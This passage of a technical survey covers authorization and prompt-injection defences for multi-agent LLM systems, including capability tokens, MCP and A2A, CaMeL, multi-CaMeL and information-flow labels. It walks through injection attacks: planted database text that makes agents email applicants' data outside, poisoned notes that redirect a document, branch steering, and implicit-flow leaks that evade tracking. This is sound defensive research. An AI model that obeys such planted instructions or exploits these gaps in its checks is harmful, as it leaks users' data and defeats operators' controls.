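A capability token is a signed piece of data that states what its holder may do. The idea comes from operating-systems research on capabilities, which Hardy favoured, and capability tokens apply it to requests sent between programs. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are capability tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. Tallam calls them the most direct ancestor of delegation in which permissions shrink as agents pass them on.

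Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The service that issues the token has a secret key *K* and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token identifier).

To add a caveat *c*₁, the holder computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passes on the identifier, *c*₁, and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The recipient can use *s*₁ as the key for a second caveat. Removing the first caveat would require *s*₀, which the recipient can't work out from *s*₁. When somebody presents the token, the service recomputes the codes from *K* and checks that every caveat holds.

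The company's orchestrator could start with a macaroon for the open tables, add the caveats "staff directory only" and "valid for five minutes", and give the result to the database agent. The orchestrator wouldn't need to contact the issuer. However, an ordinary macaroon works for anyone who copies it unless a caveat ties it to one agent's identity. The service must also be able to test each caveat. It can check the time or the name of a table, but not whether a query is "only for the manager's benefit".

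*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that requires a token for every tool call. When an agent proposes a call, a policy engine checks it and issues a signed token that specifies the agent, action, resource, session, stated purpose, expiry time and number of uses. In the paper's banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds, allows one payment and requires the agent to first have permission to check the balance. A gateway verifies the token just before the tool runs. The model supplies the stated purpose, so a hijacked agent can lie about it, but only by choosing another purpose that the policy permits.

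An agent can delegate a token only if the new token satisfies

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*,

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of uses, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The marked letters describe the new token. Because *d* falls at every step, the chain must end. Unlike *DelegateGuard*, this scheme doesn't let an agent delegate access to a smaller set of records than its own token covers.

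Suresh and Gao tested the system on two standard sets of injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. It lowered the attack success rate with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and no attack succeeded with GPT-5.4. Under attack, agents completed nearly as many of the users' tasks with the system as without it, with a difference of at most 4.18 percentage points. However, Suresh and Gao ran each test once and tested delegation only in smaller scenarios of their own. They also wrote the policies for tools and tasks they already knew, and a company with less predictable work would probably block more legitimate requests or have to write looser policies.

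### Roles, capabilities and mandatory rules

Most companies already use role-based access control, which gives permissions to roles such as "support assistant" and then assigns people or programs to those roles. It is easy to manage, but a role carries little information about the current task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a support assistant's permissions should vary with the customer and the ticket. Tallam adds that standard policy engines evaluate each request separately, so they can't block an outside email on the grounds that the agent read a confidential file earlier in the session.

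Under mandatory access control, the operator labels agents, tools and data and sets rules for how they may interact. Neither users nor agents can make exceptions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents in a framework called SEAgent. SEAgent records calls and messages as a graph, compares the paths through the graph with the operator's rules, and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

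In one smart-home example, a guest can leave messages but can't open the front door. The guest leaves a message telling the owner's agent to open it. The owner's role includes opening the door, so a role check alone would let the agent do it. A mandatory rule can forbid any path from a guest's message to the door control.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly than usual. For a request *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions, including their details, that would fulfil it. Any action outside *T*(*q*) counts as escalation, even if the agent has permission for it. This definition captures what a user wants from least privilege, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T*(*q*) is usually unknown in advance, so SEAgent has to approximate it with labels and rules.

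No attack succeeded against SEAgent in any category tested, including poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, completed up to 34% fewer and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases when tasks needed several tools. In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised the task success rate by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens. That gain probably comes from its memory component, which selects what each agent reads, rather than from the access rules.

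The result of zero warrants some caution because Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, and the rules can't protect a sensitive tool that the operator has labelled harmless. Most of the benchmark attacks were also fixed in advance, though persuasive wording matters less against a rule that doesn't depend on a model.

| Approach | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
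| Role-based access | Sets broad limits for each kind of agent | The task, the user behind it and earlier actions |
| Capability tokens | Carry narrow limits from one agent to the next | Harmful actions within those limits |
| Mandatory access control | Forbids dangerous combinations, whoever asks | Dangers that the operator didn't label or foresee |

The company can combine all three. A role would keep the notification agent away from the database, a token would limit it to one email for the manager's task, and a mandatory rule would stop any session that has read the salary table from emailing uncleared staff.

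### What the two protocols require

Agents increasingly communicate through two shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects agents to programs called servers that offer tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which began at Google, lets agents send tasks to one another, including across companies.

Authorization is optional in the July 2026 revision of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). A server that supports it over the web should follow the specification's OAuth-based rules. The server must accept only tokens issued for it and must never pass on other tokens, so a token stolen from one server is useless at another. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision mostly clarifies how to apply established OAuth practice and introduces no fundamentally new concepts.

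Under MCP, software that connects to a server should also request only the scopes it needs. If those are too narrow, the server replies with the name of the missing scope, and the software can request a new token. This is a useful form of least privilege, but the new request combines the missing scope with all the earlier ones, so the agent's permissions will tend to grow over a long session unless something else removes them.

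The specification covers the step from an agent's software to a server but has no mechanism for narrowing permissions when one agent delegates to another. Servers also often fail to meet the specification. In a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, over 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in how each authenticated users.

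The A2A protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that makes identity software for agents, describes the protocol's requirements. An agent must check authorization for every operation on a task and show callers only the tasks they may access. It can also pause a task to ask for authorization. If the caller is another agent, that agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

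The protocol deliberately doesn't define what permission the answer gives, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It also has no standard way to tie a credential to one task. The request has no field for the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer the operation from ordinary prose, and a policy engine between the two agents has nothing exact to check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The receiving agent could use the declaration to narrow the caller's permissions but never to widen them, since a hijacked caller could declare anything.

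A2A agents describe themselves in "agent cards", which they can sign. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a signature proves nobody has altered the card, but the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. It also advises against passing credentials from agent to agent, because every agent in the chain could read them.

### What frameworks and platforms enforce

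Dantuluri and Sundi examined three frameworks for building multi-agent systems, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the MCP specification. They looked for eight protections, including narrower permissions at each hand-over, tokens tied to one agent, quick revocation and checks outside the model. By default, the three frameworks provided none of them. MCP provided some, but it did not narrow permissions at each hand-over.

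The researchers ran an attack on LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. This shows which protections are missing by default, but not how often an attack would succeed. The frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, and developers can add the checks themselves. A company that installs one of them should assume it still has to do so.

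Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a small broker, a program that narrows tokens at each delegation and checks every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with a shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. This drop follows almost directly from the design, since the broker allows only what the scenario delegated. The forgery and speed results are more informative. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took under three microseconds per decision, so delay is a poor reason to leave out such checks. A stolen token still worked for an attacker who could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they haven't released the broker's code or tested the broker with a live model.

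Commercial platforms do enforce permissions, at three levels:

| Level | What it enforces now | What it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Which agent is calling and which actions its role allows | Which person's task justifies the call |
| Tool gateway | Which tools an agent may call, and which calls need approval | Whether an allowed call fits the task |
| Operating-system container | Which files, networks and programs the agent can reach | Whether an email or payment inside a permitted application is legitimate |

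Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock as an example of the first level. Each agent runs under a role, and Amazon's access system evaluates every call, which is stronger than relying on the model. But when one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions rather than a narrower set based on what the user delegated. Google's and Microsoft's platforms follow the same pattern with different components. Companies that build on these platforms have to add the user's limits themselves.

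AGNTCY's service applies rules to tool names at the gateway each time an agent makes a call, so a policy change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire. AGNTCY acknowledges that these are standing permissions and that its service doesn't yet issue permissions tied to a single task.

### Agents that can change each other's settings

The intersection rule assumes that permissions stay fixed while the agents work. Suppose the orchestrator can edit the file that lists the notification agent's tools. It could add a payment tool and then ask the notification agent to use it. Each request might pass its check, because the check would use the altered list.

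A reviewer should therefore treat the power to edit an agent's settings as equivalent to holding every permission that the edit could grant. If agent *a* can edit the settings of agent *b*, then

*R*(*a*) ⊇ *R*(*b*) ∪ *N*(*b*),

where *R* is the set of actions an agent can bring about and *N*(*b*) contains the actions that new settings could make available to *b*. If *b* can in turn edit a third agent's settings, those permissions count too. Two agents that can edit each other's settings effectively share one set of permissions, however different their official roles are.

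Permissions can also grow without an attack. An agent that a company approved for reading calendars may later gain access to email, or a tool's provider may change what the tool does. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's description changes or the agent starts delegating to a new sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called ETDI, in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition so that the platform can detect changes.

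Progent is a system that requires approval before a policy can expand. A company could likewise require a person to approve any new permission for its agents. Removing permissions is safer than adding them, but a hijacked agent could still remove them to disable another agent that performs security checks. The simplest protection is to keep settings where no agent can change them, and to update them through the process the company already uses to release software.

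### Agents owned by different organisations

Suppose the company's orchestrator starts exchanging tasks with a supplier's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The exchange with the supplier is the second situation if a contract sets the rules. The company can then require certain controls, but it can't install them on the supplier's systems or confirm on its own that they work.

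Surapani and colleagues assessed an illustrative A2A workflow between two organisations that share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or logs. The workflow met none of their seven requirements, which include traceable authority, delegation that narrows authority, and enforcement of each action. They found no documented system of this kind to test, so the rating reflects a design without extra safeguards. The underlying problem is still real, because a token that permits "finance read" is of little use if the supplier's software interprets that phrase differently.

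Verifying an agent's identity is the part of the problem closest to a solution. Today, someone often has to register each agent with each partner and exchange a secret. Under a draft standard that MCP already recommends, an agent can use a web address as its identifier and publish its public keys there, so a partner can verify it without prior registration. Another draft, IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), has agents sign their requests so that the receiving service can decide what to allow based on who sent them.

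Methods for passing limits across the boundary are less mature. Several groups are developing tokens that record each delegation in a signed chain. O'Reilly's article describes one, the Agent Identity Protocol, which the article's writer is developing, and says no such approach is in mainstream use yet. Even a perfect chain would prove only that each party signed its step, not that the supplier's employee wanted the result or that the supplier's agent hadn't followed a planted instruction before signing.

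Until such tokens are common, the company can treat the supplier's agent as an outside user with a small, fixed set of permissions. It might allow that agent to read the status of the supplier's own invoices and nothing else. The company's platform should apply this limit when it accepts a task and again before each tool call, regardless of any authority claimed in the message. The company should limit its own requests to the supplier's agent more strictly, because its permission checks no longer apply to a record once the orchestrator has sent it.

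## Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's instructions

An attacker can still misuse an agent that has narrow permissions. The company's notification agent has to be able to send email, so an attacker who gets text into its instructions can make it send a false alarm. Several designs try to prevent this by never showing untrusted text to the model that chooses the actions. They protect a single agent well, but untrusted text can still end up in an agent's instructions when another agent writes them.

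### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison assumes an injection could take it over at any moment. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores the results and passes them around.

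Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the text as a variable, VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller fills in the text.

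An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool, because that model receives only two variable names. As an exception, Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, or if a user pastes in an attacker's text.

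Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw in the pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Text planted in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

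### How CaMeL checks values as well as steps

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. If the company had a single agent with both tools, the program for the manager's question might look like this:

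```
row = query_database("directory entry for the colleague")
department = quarantined_model("Find the department", row)
send_email(to=team_list, body=department)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. Here `department` came from `row`, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, the interpreter also attaches to each value information about its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls this information capabilities, but Hardy uses the word differently.

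Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the inputs and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. The company's policy could let untrusted text into the body of an email but require every address to come from the user or the staff directory. In Bob's case, the address came from an untrusted file, so the policy could require the user to approve it.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing and maintaining these policies is a burden. It also warns that users who face too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

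### Control-flow integrity

A program's control flow is the order in which it takes its steps, including any choices between them. An agent has control-flow integrity if only trusted instructions determine which actions it can take and in what order. In symbols, the privileged model *P* writes a program

π = *P*(*u*, *e*),

where *u* is the user's instruction and *e* is other trusted information. The program then chooses each action from the results so far:

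*a*ₜ₊₁ = π(*r*₁, …, *r*ₜ).

The results *r* can affect which planned step comes next, but they can't change the program π. A complaint in the database therefore can't make the agent send an email if π has no step for sending one.

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values that the program passes to its tools, so CaMeL also needs policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a sense of how often policies are needed. It sorts 144 combinations of task and attack from the banking part of AgentDojo, the injection tests mentioned earlier. In 97 of them, the attack required a step that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, so fixing the plan should be enough. In the other 47, the plan could already include the steps that the attacker needed, such as a payment, and the attacker only had to change the details.

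### Why protecting each agent does not protect the system

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system much like the company's, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running its own copy of CaMeL with GPT-5.2. They set no policies, so they tested only control-flow integrity.

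The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack worked as follows:

1. The database agent's program ran a query and returned the result. Its privileged model never saw the planted text.
2. The orchestrator's program stored the result and had a quarantined model summarise it. The orchestrator's privileged model never saw the planted text either.
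3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent to send it.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction. Its privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program that also sent the email.

Each agent followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's instruction, so each had control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues named this failure "boundary laundering". He and colleagues found a similar problem in coding tools, where the software labelled a sub-agent's task as a user message. Willison warned in 2023 that developers should be extremely careful about feeding one model's output into another.

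Putting CaMeL on each agent stops attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that reads the planted text. OMNI-LEAK is one such attack, since it needs the database agent to make an extra query after reading a planted row. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it five times against CaMeL agents, and it failed each time. Five trials are few, but the result is expected from CaMeL's design, as long as the orchestrator doesn't send the planted text back to the database agent in a second request.

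They also prove a more general claim about hierarchical systems, where every agent except the top one takes instructions from exactly one parent. If such a system has at least two agents and any of its tools returns untrusted data, some user request will break the system's control-flow integrity, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

The proof assumes that the agents are flexible, meaning that a user can ask an agent for the result of any of its tools and have the agent use that result when it calls another tool or agent. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data has a sub-agent, a user can ask the agent to read the data and then instruct the sub-agent based on it. If the agent has only a parent, the parent can ask for the data and then send a new instruction based on the answer. In both cases, untrusted data becomes part of an agent's instructions and can influence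 its plan.

The claim is about what some request could do, so it doesn't mean every task is at risk. It also depends heavily on the assumption of flexibility. The claim doesn't apply to a system whose agents can't use tool results to write instructions for one another, which is the restriction Peters-Gill and colleagues chose to impose.

### Multi-CaMeL's two channels

Their design, multi-CaMeL, gives an agent two separate channels for calling another agent:

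- **The message** is an instruction in ordinary language. The receiving agent's privileged model reads it and writes a plan.
- **The variables** are values such as a summary or an address. The receiving agent's program can fetch them by name while it runs, but its privileged model never sees their contents.

The interpreter enforces a rule that the message must not depend on any tool output, because the orchestrator's model might still put a summary in the message even if told to use the channels properly. The rule covers trusted tools too, so the orchestrator must pass even a department name from the staff directory as a variable.

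In the company's system, the orchestrator's message could tell the notification agent to email the text in `answer` to the addresses in `team`. Text planted in `answer` could make that email misleading, but it couldn't cause a second email.

The argument that this protects the whole system begins with the user's instruction, which determines the orchestrator's plan, including every message in it. Those messages contain nothing from tools, so each sub-agent's plan also depends only on trusted text, and the same holds for any agents further down. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's plan gives one large plan for the system, written without any untrusted data.

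A second rule requires each value to keep its capabilities when it moves between agents. Without it, a policy at the notification agent couldn't detect that a number came from the salary table. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so they didn't test this part of the design. They also didn't measure how well multi-CaMeL stops an attacker from changing an address or amount within a legitimate plan.

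### What the tests found

To measure security, the researchers converted AgentDojo into a multi-agent test called MultiAgentDojo, keeping its 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, which cover office work, Slack, banking and travel. They divided the tools for each area among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. This hardly changed the average success rate on ordinary tasks. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack for each model and setting.

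They also measured task success on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark without attacks in which an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, which left 112.

Each cell below gives the result without CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent, then with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, MultiAgentDojo (%) | Tasks completed, AssetOpsBench (%) |
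|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5, 0.0, 0.0 | 69.1, 53.6, 52.6 | 88.4, 67.0, 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 86.6, 73.2, 66.0 | 87.5, 82.1, 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1, 0.5, 0.0 | 78.4, 38.1, 24.7 | 81.2, 64.3, 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 76.3, 42.3, 26.8 | 75.9, 55.4, 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 27.8, 13.4, 7.2 | 64.3, 20.5, 26.8 |
| Average | 12.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 67.6, 44.1, 35.5 | 79.5, 57.9, 54.7 |

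Putting CaMeL on each agent removed nearly all the successful attacks. Attacks still succeeded in nine of 4,745 runs (0.2%), all through boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. Nine attacks are a small sample for judging how much Multi-CaMeL adds, especially since the test's attacks weren't written to exploit boundary laundering. The job applicant attack and the proof are better reasons to take boundary laundering seriously.

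On AssetOpsBench, applying CaMeL to each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further reduction from multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for those two models on this test, but GPT-4.1 lost another 16.1 points, and the overall average is as low as 3.2 partly because Flash Lite happened to improve.

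Multi-CaMeL's extra drop in task completion was larger on MultiAgentDojo, averaging 8.7 points. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks there, possibly because they looked like a security test, which makes its scores hard to interpret. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

GPT-4.1 needed multi-CaMeL's protection most, but it completed fewer than a third as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points on MultiAgentDojo, even though no attack in that test had worked on it before the protection was added. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore give up this performance to guard against attacks that the test doesn't include. Such attacks probably exist, since the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues produced successful attacks on all 13 of its models.

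### Plans made before the data arrives

Most of the failures on ordinary tasks happened because a CaMeL agent can take only the steps written into its program, while an ordinary agent can add a step after reading a result. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The orchestrator's program sometimes continued without detecting the substitution.

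A fixed plan can also produce work that only looks complete. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, which contained planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues present a multi-CaMeL run as resisting the attack and completing the task, but the orchestrator had written its praise for one site's "clean design" into the program before any agent opened the site. The feedback was not based on the website, which is why the attacker could not influence it.

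AgentDojo probably makes planning in advance look better than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of its 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL's task success fell severely. Two other tests point the same way:

- In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), CaMeL kept attack success below 2% but completed only about 13% of tasks, even without an attack.
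- On new test cases by Chang and colleagues, CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks.

PromptArmor's result looks like a better bargain, but these were not adaptive attacks like the ones that Nasr and colleagues used against filters.

Policies reduce task success further. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, both fell to 18. The reductions that Peters-Gill and colleagues report don't include this drop, so a company that needs policies can expect a larger one.

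*Trident* (2026) presents a way for an agent to revise its plan without showing the planner any untrusted text. The planner can query a quarantined model using questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. A yes-or-no answer gives the planner at most one bit of information, which ordinary software deducts from a budget. Signals such as a failed query count against a second budget. If the two budgets total *B* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᴮ runs, as long as the trusted inputs and the models' random choices stay the same. Ten bits would allow 1,024 runs, each of which would still have to obey the policies.

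On a new set of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted content, Trident completed 54–74% under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more tasks than any other defence in the comparison, including CaMeL. Trident's design covers only one agent, so a company with several would still have to control the messages between them.

### Steering among planned branches

Untrusted data may legitimately decide which part of a plan runs. The company's program might email the duty manager if a complaint is urgent and file it otherwise. A customer can then trigger the email by making a trivial complaint sound urgent. This is branch steering, and it doesn't violate control-flow integrity because the plan already contained both branches.

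In this example it does little harm, but a plan with enough branches offers hardly any protection. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose what the agent did. The plan still met the definition of control-flow integrity because it came only from the user's request.

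Agents that operate a computer through its screen need plans with many branches because they can't predict what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get an agent to click through to the attacker's site, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan.

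*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the adapted version of CaMeL and in 67 of 74 against an ordinary agent. Fixing the plan in advance therefore made almost no difference to these attacks. The adapted version had no policies. Suitable ones could have blocked some of the attacks, though policies for mouse clicks are hard to write.

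COBRA attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything. A branch might permit requests to only one website, or payments to only one account. In its developers' tests, COBRA stopped all 199 attacks and interfered with 4 of 138 ordinary runs.

COBRA still relies on a model to write correct limits. When the researchers checked 30 sets of limits by hand, 28 were right, one was too strict and one allowed an action the user hadn't authorised. COBRA also can't judge the meaning of free text, so it can't distinguish a polite comment from an offensive one on the same page. Like CaMeL, it has difficulty with unexpected situations. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% within COBRA.

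The company could apply the same idea to its complaints by limiting the email step to one message to the duty manager, whichever branch a complaint triggers.

### Dependencies the interpreter misses

CaMeL's policies and multi-CaMeL's rule about messages both require the interpreter to track where every value came from. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can miss a dependency when a program reveals information by skipping a step.

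Suppose a program has two public variables, *x* and *y*, which both start as true. It then runs three lines:

1. If the account balance is above a threshold, set *x* to false.
2. If *x* is true, set *y* to false.
3. If *y* is true, send an email.

When the balance is high, the first line sets *x* to false, and the interpreter correctly marks *x* as secret. The program then skips the change on the second line, so *y* stays true. The interpreter marks a variable only when the program changes it, so *y* also stays public, and the policy allows the email. When the balance is low, *y* becomes false and no email goes out. Anyone watching for the email therefore learns whether the balance is high.

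Garby and colleagues also criticise how CaMeL handles failed programs. It has the model write a new program and tries again, but this retry loop runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. One bit may not matter, but an attacker can extract the whole secret if the loop keeps repeating.

Their third criticism is that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Python makes such a proof harder to produce. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features such as errors that change which code runs next make it difficult to guarantee where information goes.

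Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the second problem, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the first. The first problem matters more here than it did for a single agent without policies, because if the interpreter misses a dependency on untrusted data, that data can influence a message that the next agent trusts. Their argument for system-wide protection holds for an interpreter that tracks everything correctly, and the current one doesn't.

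LLMbda, a small programming language designed by Garby and colleagues, comes with a computer-checked proof that in a program that never overrides its labels, changing the untrusted inputs can't affect the trusted outputs, except by preventing the program from finishing. This guarantee is stronger than control-flow integrity because it also rules out branch steering.

Their test agent was allowed to override labels in its plan, because some tasks are impossible otherwise. It completed 31–36 of 48 ordinary banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No tracking system can stop that attack without also blocking the legitimate payment. The tests covered a single banking agent, so they don't show how well the approach works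 with several agents.

### Systems with other structures

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies to hierarchies in which each sub-agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend it to an agent with several parents by clearing the agent's conversation history each time a new parent calls it, because earlier answers might contain untrusted text.

They have no result yet for agents that message one another as equals, share a memory or pass information in a loop. Such systems may have no single user instruction from which to derive the whole plan. The general principle still applies, so moving text from one agent to another must not make it more trusted. If the company gave its orchestrator a memory, for example, later sessions should load saved notes as untrusted data, not as part of their instructions. Nobody has shown that this principle would be enough to secure such a system.

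### When a simpler workflow is enough

A company may not need agents that can plan arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that restricting an agent to particular kinds of work can give it useful protection. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. Three of their patterns are simpler than CaMeL and would suit parts of the company's work:

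| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the company | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Turning a staff question into one of several prepared queries | Nothing to the choice of action, unless the user pastes it into the question |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which ordinary code combines | Sorting complaints by topic | Put its own complaint in the wrong category |
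| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any data | Emailing a daily summary of complaints to a fixed list | Change the content of the summary |

These patterns are enough when the company can list the possible steps in advance and limit what passes between them to a number, a record identifier or a choice from a list. For example, when the manager asks about a colleague's department, the orchestrator could select a "department lookup", and ordinary code could run the query, check that the answer is a real department and put it in a standard email. The database and notification agents would no longer need language models for this task, so neither could treat data as an instruction.

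CaMeL and multi-CaMeL are more useful when staff requests are too varied to list but a model can still plan each task before reading the data. The company should test them on its own tasks first, because the size of the published drawbacks varies so much between models and tests.

Neither approach suits a request to follow whatever instructions an email contains. *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's intent from the attacker's here, because the user has specified only where to look. The company could ask the user to name the sender, the purpose and a spending limit, which would give its software something to check.

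## Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

An agent can follow only its user's instructions and still email a salary figure to the wrong colleague. Access control decides whether the agent may open the salary table, but not what happens to the figures afterwards. Under information-flow control, software attaches labels to data, copies them to anything made from the data, and checks them before the data leaves the system or influences an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate that allows or denies entry, whereas information-flow control follows the data past the gate. A reference monitor can apply both kinds of control.

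### Two labels and the rules for combining them

A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. The simplest integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Trusted data can still be wrong, because the label only means that no outsider could have influenced it.

A full label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is the trust level. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

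(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)),

with untrusted counting as lower than trusted. The reader sets combine by the rule already given for summaries, and one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A more detailed integrity label lists every source that contributed, and combining two such labels means taking the union of the lists. CaMeL's labels have this form in the formal model by Garby and colleagues.

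The company can derive most labels from records it already has. The database's access rules specify who can read the data, and any table that customers or junior employees can write to is untrusted. The company needs to assign these first labels carefully because every later check relies on them.

### Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev

Suppose Ben asks the orchestrator to summarise two internal documents and send the summary to Dev. Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the first document, while Ben and Dev may read the second. The summary's readers are

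{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Dev} = {Ben}.

The platform therefore blocks the notification agent's message to Dev. Dev is allowed to read the second document, but the summary could reveal what is in the first. The platform would let the agent send Dev a summary of the second document alone.

Ben then asks the orchestrator to add some facts from a public web page. Because the page is public, adding them doesn't change who may read the summary. But the summary becomes untrusted, since anyone could have written the page.

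Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, propose two rules for using such labels:

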